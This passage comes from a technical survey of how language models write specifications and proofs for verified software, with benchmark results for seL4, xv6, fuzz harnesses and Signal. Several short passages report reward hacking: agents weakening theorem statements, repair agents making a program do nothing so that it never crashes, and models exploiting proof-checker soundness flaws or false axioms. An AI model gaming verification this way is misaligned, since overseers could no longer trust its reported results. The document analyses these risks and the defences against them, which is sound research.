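Logical equivalence requires the two specifications to give the same condition and next state for every state and argument. Equivalent specifications get the same results, unless the solver times out on one of them. But two specifications can also get the same results without being equivalent, because *K* is finite and may not include a version on which their results differ.

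To see this, take a specification of `close` as a list of requirements, and compare it with a weaker one that omits the process's count of open descriptors:

| Kernel version | Full specification | Weaker specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes |
| Does not clear the descriptor's table entry | Fails | Fails |
| Does not lower the file's reference count | Fails | Fails |
| Does not lower the process's count of descriptors | Fails | Passes |

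If *K* lacked the version in the last row, the scoring rule would treat the two specifications as equally good.

In practice the gap is smaller, because Hyperkernel's specifications are functions and *K* includes correct versions of the kernel. The oracle specification passes on the correct code, and a successful answer must pass on it too. So for every permitted starting state and argument, both specifications give a next state that matches the same contents of memory. They can differ only in fields that the equivalence function does not tie to memory, or on starting states that the representation invariant excludes.

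Some of those differences are harmless. The oracle for `sys_close` requires the descriptor's table entry to be below the size of the file table, which the invariant already guarantees. An answer without this condition would describe the same kernel even though it would not be logically equivalent to the oracle, and the scoring rule would rightly accept it.

If the set had no correct version, the oracle would fail on every version and a nonsensical answer might too, so the rule would be a much weaker test. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the answer to reveal the same inconsistencies as the oracle, not just the same number of failures.

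A pass in OSVBENCH is therefore good evidence that the answer agrees with the experts' specification, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. A model that corrected a mistake in their specification would be marked wrong. More importantly, the rule requires both an expert's specification and a kernel known to be correct, and the developers of a new kernel have neither. They have one version of the code, which may contain bugs, and they can use the verifier only to check whether a specification agrees with that code.

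### Measuring completeness with planted faults

Le-Cong, Le and Murray's benchmark, FormalBench, tests the specifications that language models write for small Java programs. A verifier, OpenJML, checks whether each specification is consistent with its program. A second tool estimates completeness by making mutants, which are copies of the program with a small fault, and counting how many of them violate the specification.

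One program in the benchmark takes two numbers, *num* and *t*, and adds 2 to *num* in a loop that runs *t* times. Three possible mutants show how the measure works, if *t* is at least 1:

| Mutant | Its result | Violates "result = *num* + 2*t*"? | Violates "result ≥ *num*"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 each time | *num* + 3*t* | Yes | No |
| Subtracts 2 each time | *num* − 2*t* | Yes | Yes |
| Stops one round early | *num* + 2(*t* − 1) | Yes | No |

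Both specifications are true of the original program, so the verifier accepts both. Their completeness scores on these mutants are 100% and 33%.

Le-Cong and colleagues compared the measure with human judgement on 20 specifications. The eight that people considered complete scored 0.91 on average, and the twelve they considered incomplete scored 0.77. The measure also agreed well with people on which of two incomplete specifications was better (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It is useful for comparing specifications, but an incomplete one can still reject three quarters of the mutants, so a high score does not show that a specification is complete.

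The models did badly on consistency. The best result came from DeepSeek-V3, which wrote specifications that verified for 16.6% of the 700 programs. The specifications that verified tended to be fairly complete, at 89.6% for the same model and prompt. The two figures have to be read together, because CodeLlama scored 100% for completeness with a success rate of 0.1%, or about one program.

FormalBench cannot detect an unfaithful specification by itself, because both of its measures treat the program as correct. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore checked the programs first. They started with 966, found that 824 passed the supplied tests, and kept 700 after reviewing the code by hand and adding harder tests. This approach would take kernel developers a lot of work, since establishing that the code is correct is the purpose of verification.

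### Measuring specifications with examples

CODESPECBENCH judges specifications by examples of right and wrong behaviour. A model reads an English description and writes two Python functions, a precondition for the inputs and a postcondition for the result. The benchmark runs these functions on the examples, and the specification passes only if it accepts every valid example and rejects every invalid one.

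Chen and colleagues built their 2,494 single-function tasks from problems on the programming site LeetCode. Models generated inputs, and the site's official judging system determined which were valid and supplied the correct outputs. Wrong outputs came from faulty solutions written by other models. Each task had about 100 valid and 118 invalid examples.

The other 500 tasks come from bugs that developers fixed in real Python projects. The benchmark inserts the model's conditions around the affected functions and runs the project's tests. The conditions should hold for the repaired version and fail for the buggy one.

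| Model | Accepts all valid examples | Rejects all invalid examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single functions** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| **Whole projects** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |

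The specifications for single functions were mostly too weak. In a closer analysis of two models, about half of the failures involved the types or ranges of values. A missing range check on an argument can be a security hole in a kernel, as in the xv6 bug with the negative buffer size.

On whole projects, the pattern reversed and most specifications rejected valid behaviour. Many failed because the model got the dependencies between parts of the project wrong. A condition that crashes every time it runs also rejects the buggy version, so some of the apparent completeness here may be accidental.

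The same models were far better at writing code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 77.2% on fixing the bugs in these projects and 20.2% on specifying the repaired behaviour. The comparison is rough, because the 77.2% comes from the company's own report. Even so, a model that can write a correct program does not seem equally able to state what makes it correct.

Imperfect specifications were still somewhat useful. When Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each problem and used its own specification to choose among them, the share of correct first choices rose from 59.4% to 62.2%.

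### Examples that need proofs

Running examples works for specifications that a computer can execute, but many formal specifications contain statements such as "for all *i*", which a computer may have no procedure for evaluating. Coins, the evaluation framework of Yang and colleagues, handles these by proving each example in Rocq. To test a specification of the sorting function on one input and its correct output, a model must prove that the pair satisfies all three clauses.

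Coins covers the 164 short Python exercises of the HumanEval benchmark. Each has about 756 right examples on average and ten wrong ones, which come from mutants of the reference program. If the model can prove that a wrong example satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for the main results, with up to three attempts at each:

| Who wrote the specifications | Compiled in Rocq | First right example proved | All right examples proved |
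|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not reported | 75.61% | 30.49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% |

The researchers spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing the expert specifications, but these passed on only 50 of the 164 exercises, compared with 46 (28.05%) for Gemini, the best model. Most of the failures among the experts' specifications probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs, so Gemini's 28.05% is not an estimate of how many of its specifications were right.

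Yang and colleagues note that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a proof attempt may fail because of either the specification or the prover. They chose single examples partly to make the proofs easier. CLEVER, an earlier benchmark that required full proofs of equivalence with a reference specification, had a success rate of only 0.621%.

No specification that passed the tests with correct examples failed the tests with incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications of simple programs are usually precise once they pass enough examples. CODESPECBENCH suggests otherwise, since weak specifications were the main problem on its single functions. The HumanEval exercises may be easier, but Coins also uses a less strict test. A model first judges whether a specification accepts an incorrect example, and tries to prove that it does only if the judgment is yes. If the model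 misjudges the example or cannot find the proof, a weak specification passes.

The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are out of date. The difficulty of measurement has changed less, because each method needs an independent record of what the program should do, in the form of checked programs, official answers or reviewed examples.

### The specification bottleneck

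Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their article responds to Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

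Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find more, but they deny that such a run shows the remaining code is correct. A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions. People still have to establish that the definitions describe the actual program and that the theorem is the one they want to prove.

In the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, a model's TLA+ specification of ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating servers, described the code incorrectly. It used a set to store the votes a server had received, so outdated votes remained. The real code uses a map, in which a new vote replaces the old one. A proof about the set could be valid and still not apply to ZooKeeper. Hyperkernel is less exposed to this risk because its verifier translates the compiled code mechanically.

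Hyperkernel shares the risk of proving the wrong theorem. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

The company has a stake in the conclusion, but the idea is older than the current models. Rozier (2016) called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aerospace and other autonomous systems. In *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues also describe producing good specifications as a longstanding problem.

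Specification took only about a twentieth of the combined effort on seL4, but that share was small because the proofs took so much work. The proofs also exposed hundreds of places where the specification needed to change, and each time people decided what the kernel ought to do. If an agent makes those changes on its own, it still finishes the proof, but people may not notice that what it proves has changed.

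Language models score high on OSVBENCH when given a guide to Hyperkernel's conventions, which suggests that they are making specifications easier to write. Knowing whether a specification is right then becomes a bigger obstacle than writing it.

### Ways to catch a wrong specification

Developers have several ways to check a specification without an oracle. Invariants are the best tested of these for kernels, and they caught mistakes in Hyperkernel's own state machine. The verifier automatically applies them to every system call, but they miss the kind of permission error described above for `sys_close`.

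Examples can expose some of the errors in an accepted specification. For `sys_map_proc`, one example would be enough: a request with write access must leave the state unchanged. A Hyperkernel specification is a Python function, so a developer can run it on a concrete state and check the result without using the kernel's code. Yang and colleagues note that their method needs only a description, the input and output formats, and some right and wrong examples.

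Existing tests are a ready source of such examples. *FVSpec*, from the formal-methods company Galois, goes further by using tests that check a general property on many generated inputs. Galois collected 11,039 of these tests from Python projects and had AI agents translate them into Lean specifications. The translations can introduce mistakes, so they need checking too. Examples also don't help with a rule that nobody thought to test.

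Another safeguard is to have two people or models write the specification separately and ask the solver whether the results differ. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two versions, the query is

∃ *S*, *a*: *t*₁(*S*, *a*) ≠ *t*₂(*S*, *a*)

Any solution is a concrete case on which the authors disagree, and a developer can check the English description to decide who is right. This requires neither an oracle nor a correct kernel. It would work best if at least one author saw only the description, because that author could not copy a bug from the code. The description would then have to give details such as exact limits, which OSVBENCH's descriptions often leave to the code. Neither OSVBENCH study tried this.

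Agreement between the two versions would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because separate authors can make the same mistake and two answers from one model are hardly independent. Models can also miss errors when used as judges. In a study of specifications for the Verus verifier, cited by Tolmach and Klaus, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

The remaining check is human review, which is possible because a specification is shorter than the code. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes a specification as a summary that people can examine instead of the system itself. Hyperkernel's two specifications total 1,067 lines, about a seventh of the kernel's length. The 263 lines of the declarative specification are the easiest to review, but they omit the rule about who may close whose files, which appears only in the state-machine specification.

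A reviewer who reads a specification line by line can confirm that each condition makes sense and still overlook one that is missing. It is safer to start from the description and look for the condition that corresponds to each sentence. For `sys_map_proc`, the reviewer would find that no condition in the faulty specification matches the sentence about write access. If the description also omits the rule, the reviewer has to know from another source what the kernel's users expect.

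## Larger and concurrent systems, where proofs must be written too

With Hyperkernel, someone writes a specification and Z3 finds the proof. Few other kernels allow this. Most contain loops without a small fixed bound, run on several processors at once, and consist of existing code that nobody will redesign for a solver. Verifying such a kernel requires writing the proof as well as the specification, along with many intermediate statements about how the code works internally.

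In 2026, language models wrote proofs of this kind that were many times longer than seL4's. In most of these projects the model received a finished theorem statement to prove, so its success doesn't show how well it could have written the statement itself.

### Loops and lemmas

The Unix version of `dup` has to find the lowest free descriptor. Its search might look like this:

```c
for (fd = 0; fd < n; fd++)
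    if (table[fd] == 0)
        return fd;
```

A verifier can unroll this loop if `n` is a small constant. To cover every `n`, the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time the loop is about to test an entry. Here the invariant is that every descriptor below `fd` is in use:

∀ *j*: 0 ≤ *j* < fd ⇒ table(*j*) ≠ 0

The invariant holds at the start, because there are no descriptors below 0. If the loop finds entry `fd` in use and moves on, the invariant holds for the next value too. When the loop returns `fd`, that entry is free and all the lower ones are in use, so `fd` is the lowest free descriptor, as the specification requires. None of these steps depends on the size of `n`.

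A caller of `dup` does not need to know this invariant, and a mistake in it does little harm. If it is false or too weak, one of the steps fails and the proof cannot be completed. A model can therefore guess at invariants freely, but a wrong guess at the specification may go unnoticed.

Each step becomes a lemma, a small theorem that serves a larger proof. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can fail to prove such a lemma even when the idea is obvious. In its example, the entries of an array must fit into 32 bits. One assumption covers the entries before position *i*, another covers entry *i*, and the lemma concerns any position up to and including *i*. An earlier agent, AutoRocq, saw that it had to treat the last position separately, but it failed to recognise the assumption it needed, which was written with a defined name, `is_sint32`. It looked up the definition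 but never substituted it, and tried other approaches until its budget ran out.

Their own agent, ProofCoder, at first overlooked the last position. Rocq's response showed that ProofCoder still had to prove a strict inequality, so it added the missing case and kept the parts of the proof that worked. In its best configuration, ProofCoder proved 60% of 280 lemmas about C programs, compared with 47% for AutoRocq, at about half the cost. Eighty of the lemmas concern Linux kernel code, including `memmove` and `strcpy`.

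The agent could not change the lemma statements, so this tests only its ability to write proofs. Nobody has established that the other 200 lemmas are all provable, and some of the failures may be on false lemmas.

### Proofs about seL4

The seL4 project has about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. That paper and another from early 2026 tested language models on them. People had already written the specifications and every theorem statement, so the models wrote only the proofs, in Isabelle.

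One of the theorems is about an operation that swaps two capabilities between two places in the kernel's records. It has the form of a Hoare triple, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* holds before program *C* runs, *Q* holds afterwards:

{no dangling pointers, and both capabilities are valid where they will go} swap {no dangling pointers}

The human proof has three short steps. It unfolds the definition of the swap, then relies mainly on `wp`, a command that reasons backwards from *Q* to what must hold before *C* runs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove the theorem, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. They identified it as coming from seL4 and chose some suitable commands, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist. Models working on Hyperkernel without a guide had similar trouble with that project's notation.

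The researchers therefore trained small models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, on existing seL4 proofs and used them in a proof search. The model receives the current proof state (the remaining goals and available assumptions) and suggests several next steps. Isabelle tries each one, and if it rejects a step, a repair program keeps the useful part and substitutes another command or a lemma with a similar name.

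Two of Isabelle's tools then look for counterexamples to the resulting goals. Suppose the goal is that *n* + 2 is even whenever *n* is even, and a step drops the assumption about *n*. The remaining goal is false for *n* = 1, so no further steps can complete the proof, and the search abandons that branch. The search then continues from whichever remaining state the model rates most likely. If it gets stuck, it calls Sledgehammer, a tool that looks for relevant lemmas in the library and tries to finish the proof with them.

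In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their model write the whole proof at once, without feedback from Isabelle. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of how the step changes the proof state. The same model had generated the explanations before this training.

| | Tree search | AutoReal |
|---|---|---|
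| What the model receives | The current proof state | The theorem, with relevant definitions and lemmas |
| What it writes | One step at a time | A complete proof, with an explanation of each step |
| Size of the model | 1.7 or 7 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Theorems in the test | seL4 theorems from the FVEL benchmark | 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof |
| Share proved | Up to 77.6% | 51.67% |

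The two success rates come from different sets of theorems, so they do not show which method is better. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues report, from 27.06% to 51.67%, has the same problem, because the earlier figure is GPT-4's score on a separate selection of 340 theorems. On the FVEL benchmark, models of similar size trained by its creators had proved only 88 of 1,077 theorems, or 8%.

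Zhang and colleagues kept the proofs of their test theorems out of the training data they built. However, seL4's proofs are public, and the underlying model may already have been trained on them. Their system proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects, about the same share as on seL4.

AutoReal's prompts also remove some of the work. In one example, the theorem is about a function that looks up capabilities, and the prompt contains the function's definition and a lemma about going through a list, which are nearly all the proof needs. Someone working on a new theorem would first have to find that lemma among thousands of others, or realise that it did not exist and prove it.

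In the tree-search study, sharing the work with the system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. This is useful to a project that already has its theorems, for example when a change to the kernel breaks old proofs. It is weaker evidence about starting from scratch, because the models were given the invariants, lemmas and specifications that the original seL4 team had to work out. Failed proofs led that team to change the specifications hundreds of times.

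*VeruSAGE*, a benchmark from 2025, has the same limitation, since its specifications are fixed and it tests only proof writing. It contains 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus. The model has to supply the loop invariants, lemmas and assertions that Verus's solver cannot find. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks.

### Several processors at once

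Two processors that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and two that take twenty steps each can do so in about 138 billion. A kernel takes millions of steps a second, so neither a tester nor a solver can check every ordering one by one.

Even `count++` can go wrong. The processor loads the number, adds one and stores the result, and another processor may act in between:

| Processor A | Processor B | `count` in memory |
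|---|---|---|
| Loads 5 | | 5 |
| | Loads 5 | 5 |
| Stores 6 | | 6 |
| | Stores 6 | 6 |

Two increments have raised `count` by only one. If `count` were a file's reference count, the kernel might later free the file while a program was still using it. Kernels prevent this with locks, which only one processor can hold at a time.

Hyperkernel's specifications give the state after a system call as a function of the state before it. This form does not suit a concurrent kernel, where another processor can change the state while the call is running. The specification has to describe what each processor may rely on during the call.

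Language models often describe concurrent systems inaccurately. SysMoBench tests specification without requiring proofs, and its systems include the locks in Asterinas, a kernel written in Rust. Leading models average 46% for agreement with the real systems and 41% for the expected invariants. These scores are lower than the best proof scores on seL4 and in VeruSAGE, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

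### A proof of the whole xv6 kernel

People and AI agents worked together on the autumn 2026 proof of xv6, a concurrent kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* models a machine with eight processor cores, in which interrupts can arrive at any moment, devices write to memory on their own, and the power can fail. The researchers used the existing kernel and changed little except to fix the bugs they found, whereas Hyperkernel's designers had rewritten xv6's system calls to suit a solver.

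Concurrent separation logic makes the number of interleavings manageable by keeping track of ownership. A proof about a piece of code may read or write a memory location only if it owns that location, and no other proof can own it for writing at the same time. While a lock is free, the lock itself owns the data it protects. In simplified form, with *P* standing for ownership of that data, the specifications of the two lock operations are:

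{*l* is a lock for *P*} acquire(*l*) {*P*}

{*l* is a lock for *P*, and *P*} release(*l*) {*l* is a lock for *P*}

For the shared counter, *P* means ownership of `count`, whatever its value. The proof of `count++` gets *P* from `acquire`, so it can treat the three instructions as if no other processor existed. It must return *P* before the lock is free again. A general theorem, proved once, guarantees that pieces of code verified this way remain correct under every interleaving.

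The lock needs its own proof, which depends on an atomic instruction that swaps a register with a memory location in a single step. If two processors try to take the lock at the same time, one finds it free and the other keeps trying.

At the top of the proof is a theorem about what appears on the console. It covers the kernel together with the shell and a few small programs, such as `echo`, which prints the text it receives:

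| Event | Does the theorem allow it? |
|---|---|
| The user types `echo foo` and `foo` appears | Yes |
| The user types `echo foo` and the shell reports that it could not start `echo` | Yes, because memory may run out |
| The user types `echo foo` and `bar` appears | No |
| The user overwrites the shell's program file, and arbitrary text appears | Yes, but the kernel's invariants still hold |
| The user types `echo foo` and nothing ever appears | Yes |

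To satisfy this theorem, the kernel must start programs, manage memory, switch between processes and read the disk correctly. The theorem also covers files that survive a loss of power. It is short compared with a specification of every system call, and a reader can judge it without knowing the kernel's data structures.

The theorem does not require the system to produce any output, so a machine that did nothing would satisfy it. The researchers therefore ran xv6 in an emulator and checked that it responded. They did not prove that every process eventually makes progress, or that one process cannot learn another's data. Nickel proved a property like the second for much simpler systems.

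The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, even though xv6 is small and students had been reading its code for years. A flaw like the one in Linux that appears only within six processor instructions would make such a proof fail if it broke one of the kernel's invariants.

This project involved both specification and proof, but the researchers and Claude Code shared the work, so it does not measure how well a model can do either on its own. An error in an intermediate specification would either prevent Rocq from accepting the whole proof or not affect the final theorem, but an error in the statement of the final theorem would not be caught this way.

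The result is evidence that a kernel can be practical to verify even if it wasn't designed for verification. But Linux is thousands of times larger than xv6, and no comparable theorem exists for it.

### Turning tests into theorems

Most software has no formal specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a way to start without one. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, took fuzz tests that developers had already written for open-source libraries. Anthropic's model, Claude, proved that these tests could not fail on any input below a certain size.

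The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library there has one or more fuzz harnesses, small programs that take a string of bytes from the fuzzer and pass it to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program if it accesses memory wrongly or does something undefined.
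2. Theorem's software combines the program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. From these it generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

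Let *b* be the input and *e* everything the environment may do, such as where it places memory or how the operating system responds to a request. The theorem then has this form:

∀ *b*, *e*: size(*b*) < 64 MB ⇒ run(*b*, *e*) exits normally

The fuzzer had checked this statement for some values of *b*, and the proof covers every value up to the limit. The limit is configurable, but raising it requires generating the theorem again and repeating the proof.

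Anthropic applied the method to 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, including some that only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

An agent that may change the program can easily cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every change. These measures reduce the risk, but someone still has to look at the repairs.

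The proofs come to about 180 million lines. OpenNET gives a typical size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof has about 180 lines for each of the kernel's 8,725 instructions, although that count includes the general framework and the proofs of the user programs. People don't need to read any of these lines, but producing them takes a lot of computation. Lim and colleagues list token use among the things that would have to fall before verification could become routine. Libraries often share code, and reusing proofs about it would save some of this work.

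The environment model also assumes a single thread and no libraries that load at run time. The programs people use are mostly built for other processors and usually lack the sanitizers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a step towards covering them. Two security groups, Zellic and V12, used language models with expert guidance to prove a theorem about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors and have a more complicated instruction set.

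### One use of a library

A bigger limitation lies in the harness, which uses the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. It keeps the data's total length in `cap` and the current position in `pos`, and its reading function looks like this in condensed form:

```c
int h_read(handle_t *h, uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (h->pos >= h->cap) return 0;
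    if (len > h->cap) len = h->cap;
    memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
    h->pos += len;
    return (int)len;
}
```

The third line should limit `len` to the bytes that remain, `cap - pos`, but limits it to the total. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. At the first read `pos` is 0, so the two limits are the same and a proof that the harness never crashes would be valid.

A program that reads 40 bytes twice from data of 64 bytes runs into the bug:

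| | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|
| First read | 64 | 40 |
| Second read | 24 | 40, of which 16 lie beyond the end |

The function is meant for reading in pieces, so this program uses it correctly. Someone who saw the library labeled "verified" would reasonably expect the proof to cover this use.

Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses instead. The harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes", "read 40 bytes", "close", and makes the corresponding library calls. A proof for all inputs then covers all sequences of calls. The harness must leave out sequences that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening, because a crash there would be the caller's fault.

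Lim and colleagues had AI agents study each library's code and documentation to find those rules. One agent wrote the harness, and another used temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, to state the rules about the order of calls. The researchers then checked the harnesses by hand. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries as open problems, without proofs. The proofs are harder to write because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next.

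The harness is a specification too, and it can also be wrong. If an agent inferred from the faulty code that callers may read only once, the harness would exclude the second read and the proof would miss the bug. The same danger arises when a model copies a kernel's bugs into its specification.

A library may assume that its callers follow the rules, but a kernel has to withstand programs that deliberately break them. A harness for a kernel would therefore have to cover every sequence of system calls with every argument. Hyperkernel's theorems do this by starting from any state that satisfies the invariants. The xv6 proof also allows for arbitrary user programs.

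### Security guarantees in Signal

A program that never crashes can still fail to protect its users, as a messaging app would if it sent every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that write proofs in Lean, to security properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the system verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions.

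Here too, the theorem concerns a harness. It covers sessions and messages between two people but not the rest of libsignal, Signal's software library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines and EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million, perhaps because they count different parts.

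Cryptographers have long proved theorems about protocols on paper or in idealised models. Such a theorem does not help if the code implements the protocol incorrectly, for example by using the wrong key. A proof about the compiled program can rule out such mistakes, but only if its specification expresses the protection that users expect. Writing such a specification takes more thought than stating that a program never crashes, a property that has the same form for every program.

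### From no crashes to full behaviour

The word "verified" thus covers theorems of very different strength. Absence of crashes is at one end. At the other is functional correctness, which means that the code does everything its specification requires. Some results fall in between:

| Verified code | What the theorem requires | What the theorem still permits |
|---|---|---|
| 239 fuzz harnesses | A normal exit and no failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB | Wrong results that no assertion checks |
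| Signal harness | Cryptographic protections for messages between two people | Faults in other parts of the library |
| xv6 | The right console output for certain commands, and intact kernel invariants whatever programs run | A system that stops responding, or leaks of data between processes |
| Hyperkernel | The right next state after every system call | Wrong error codes |
| seL4 | Only behaviour that the abstract specification allows | Whatever that specification leaves open |

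A harness with assertions can move a theorem up this scale. Some harnesses for compression libraries compress the input, decompress the result and check that it equals the original. If this check can never fail, no data is ever lost. But a compressor that returned its input unchanged would also pass, so even this check only partly specifies what a compression library should do.

A public standard can provide a fuller specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the standard RFC 1950, according to OpenNET. This is the closest result in Anthropic's project to a proof of a kernel's functional correctness, although it covers only one self-contained component. The standard is written in English, so a person or a model first had to translate it into formal statements. Most kernel code has no such standard. Linux's system calls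 have manual pages and years of established behaviour, but many details are defined only in the code.

Where a reference program exists, testing can show whether a formal specification describes it accurately. In an example from the same project, described by OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs that differed. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed them, because it compares the new interpreter with the formal account and not with CPython itself.

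## Why a checked result can deserve trust when its author does not

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, argued for AI-written proofs in a 2026 call for proposals, saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes this line in an account of Keystone, a project funded under that call and unrelated to the security monitor of the same name. The project's researchers want machine-checked guarantees for the software that serves language models to many customers at once, where a failure of isolation could expose one customer's queries to another. AI is to do a large share of the work, but nobody should have to accept its results unchecked.

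That hope rests on five premises:

1. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the theorem really follows from the stated assumptions.
3. The specification in the theorem says what people want.
4. The theorem's model of the hardware and the rest of the environment is accurate.
5. The code in the theorem is the code that runs.

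If all five are true, the running system does what people want, whether an expert wrote the proof or a language model found it after a thousand failed attempts.

Under this argument, we don't have to trust the author to get the proof right. But if the same author also wrote the specification, the hardware model or the kernel's build scripts, a mistake in any of these can make a premise false without making the proof fail.

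### Finding a proof and checking it

A proof assistant breaks every proof into small steps, each of which must match one of a fixed set of rules. One such rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". The author has to choose the steps, while the checker only has to compare each step with its rule. There are about 10⁴³ ways to apply ten of seL4's roughly 20,000 theorems and lemmas in sequence, and the checker has to check only the sequence the author chose.

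This premise still holds when the author is an AI, and it matters more. Reading the xv6 proof at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 111 days, longer than the 102 days the whole project took. The researchers did not inspect the proof, because Rocq had checked it. Mathematicians are in a similar position with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

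### A solver's verdict and a proof that others can recheck

It is easier to trust the soundness of a small program than that of a large one. In Rocq and Lean, a small core that implements only the rules of the logic rechecks every step of a proof, however elaborate the tools that produced it. Hyperkernel relies on Z3, a large program with many interacting algorithms, and treats its result as final.

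When Z3 reports that a formula can be true, it supplies values that anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. It has no such values to supply when it reports that a formula cannot be true, so that result deserves less trust, even though it is the one that counts as a proof of the kernel.

A solver can make up for this by writing down its reasoning. Take `sys_map_proc`, which must reject requests for write access. To violate the rule, a request would have to ask for write access and succeed. The solver can refute this in five steps:

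| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a request asks for write access, the call fails | The code |
| 2 | The request asks for write access | The supposed violation |
| 3 | The call succeeds | The supposed violation |
| 4 | The call fails | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Contradiction | Steps 3 and 4 |

A very short program could check this record without the clever methods used to find it. The record for a whole system call would be far longer, but each step would be just as simple. Some solvers can produce such records. Hyperkernel's proof does not use one, so its users have to trust Z3 itself. Hyperkernel's developers repeated the proof with many monthly versions of Z3, which is useful but weaker than checking a record, because successive versions share most of their code.

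Even a perfect record would not remove the need to trust Hyperkernel's verifier. If the verifier translated an instruction into the wrong formula, the solver would correctly refute a formula that misrepresents the code.

Language models are more likely than human authors to exploit a soundness flaw in a proof checker. A person who stumbles on such a flaw will usually notice that the result is absurd and report it, but a model whose training rewards accepted proofs gets the same reward for exploiting the flaw as for writing a valid proof. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

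An author can also cheat without finding any flaw. Lean lets users declare axioms, statements it accepts without proof, and a single false axiom makes every statement provable. A reader can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. According to Keles, a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new proof. It checks that the proof establishes a statement kept in a separate file and uses only permitted axioms.

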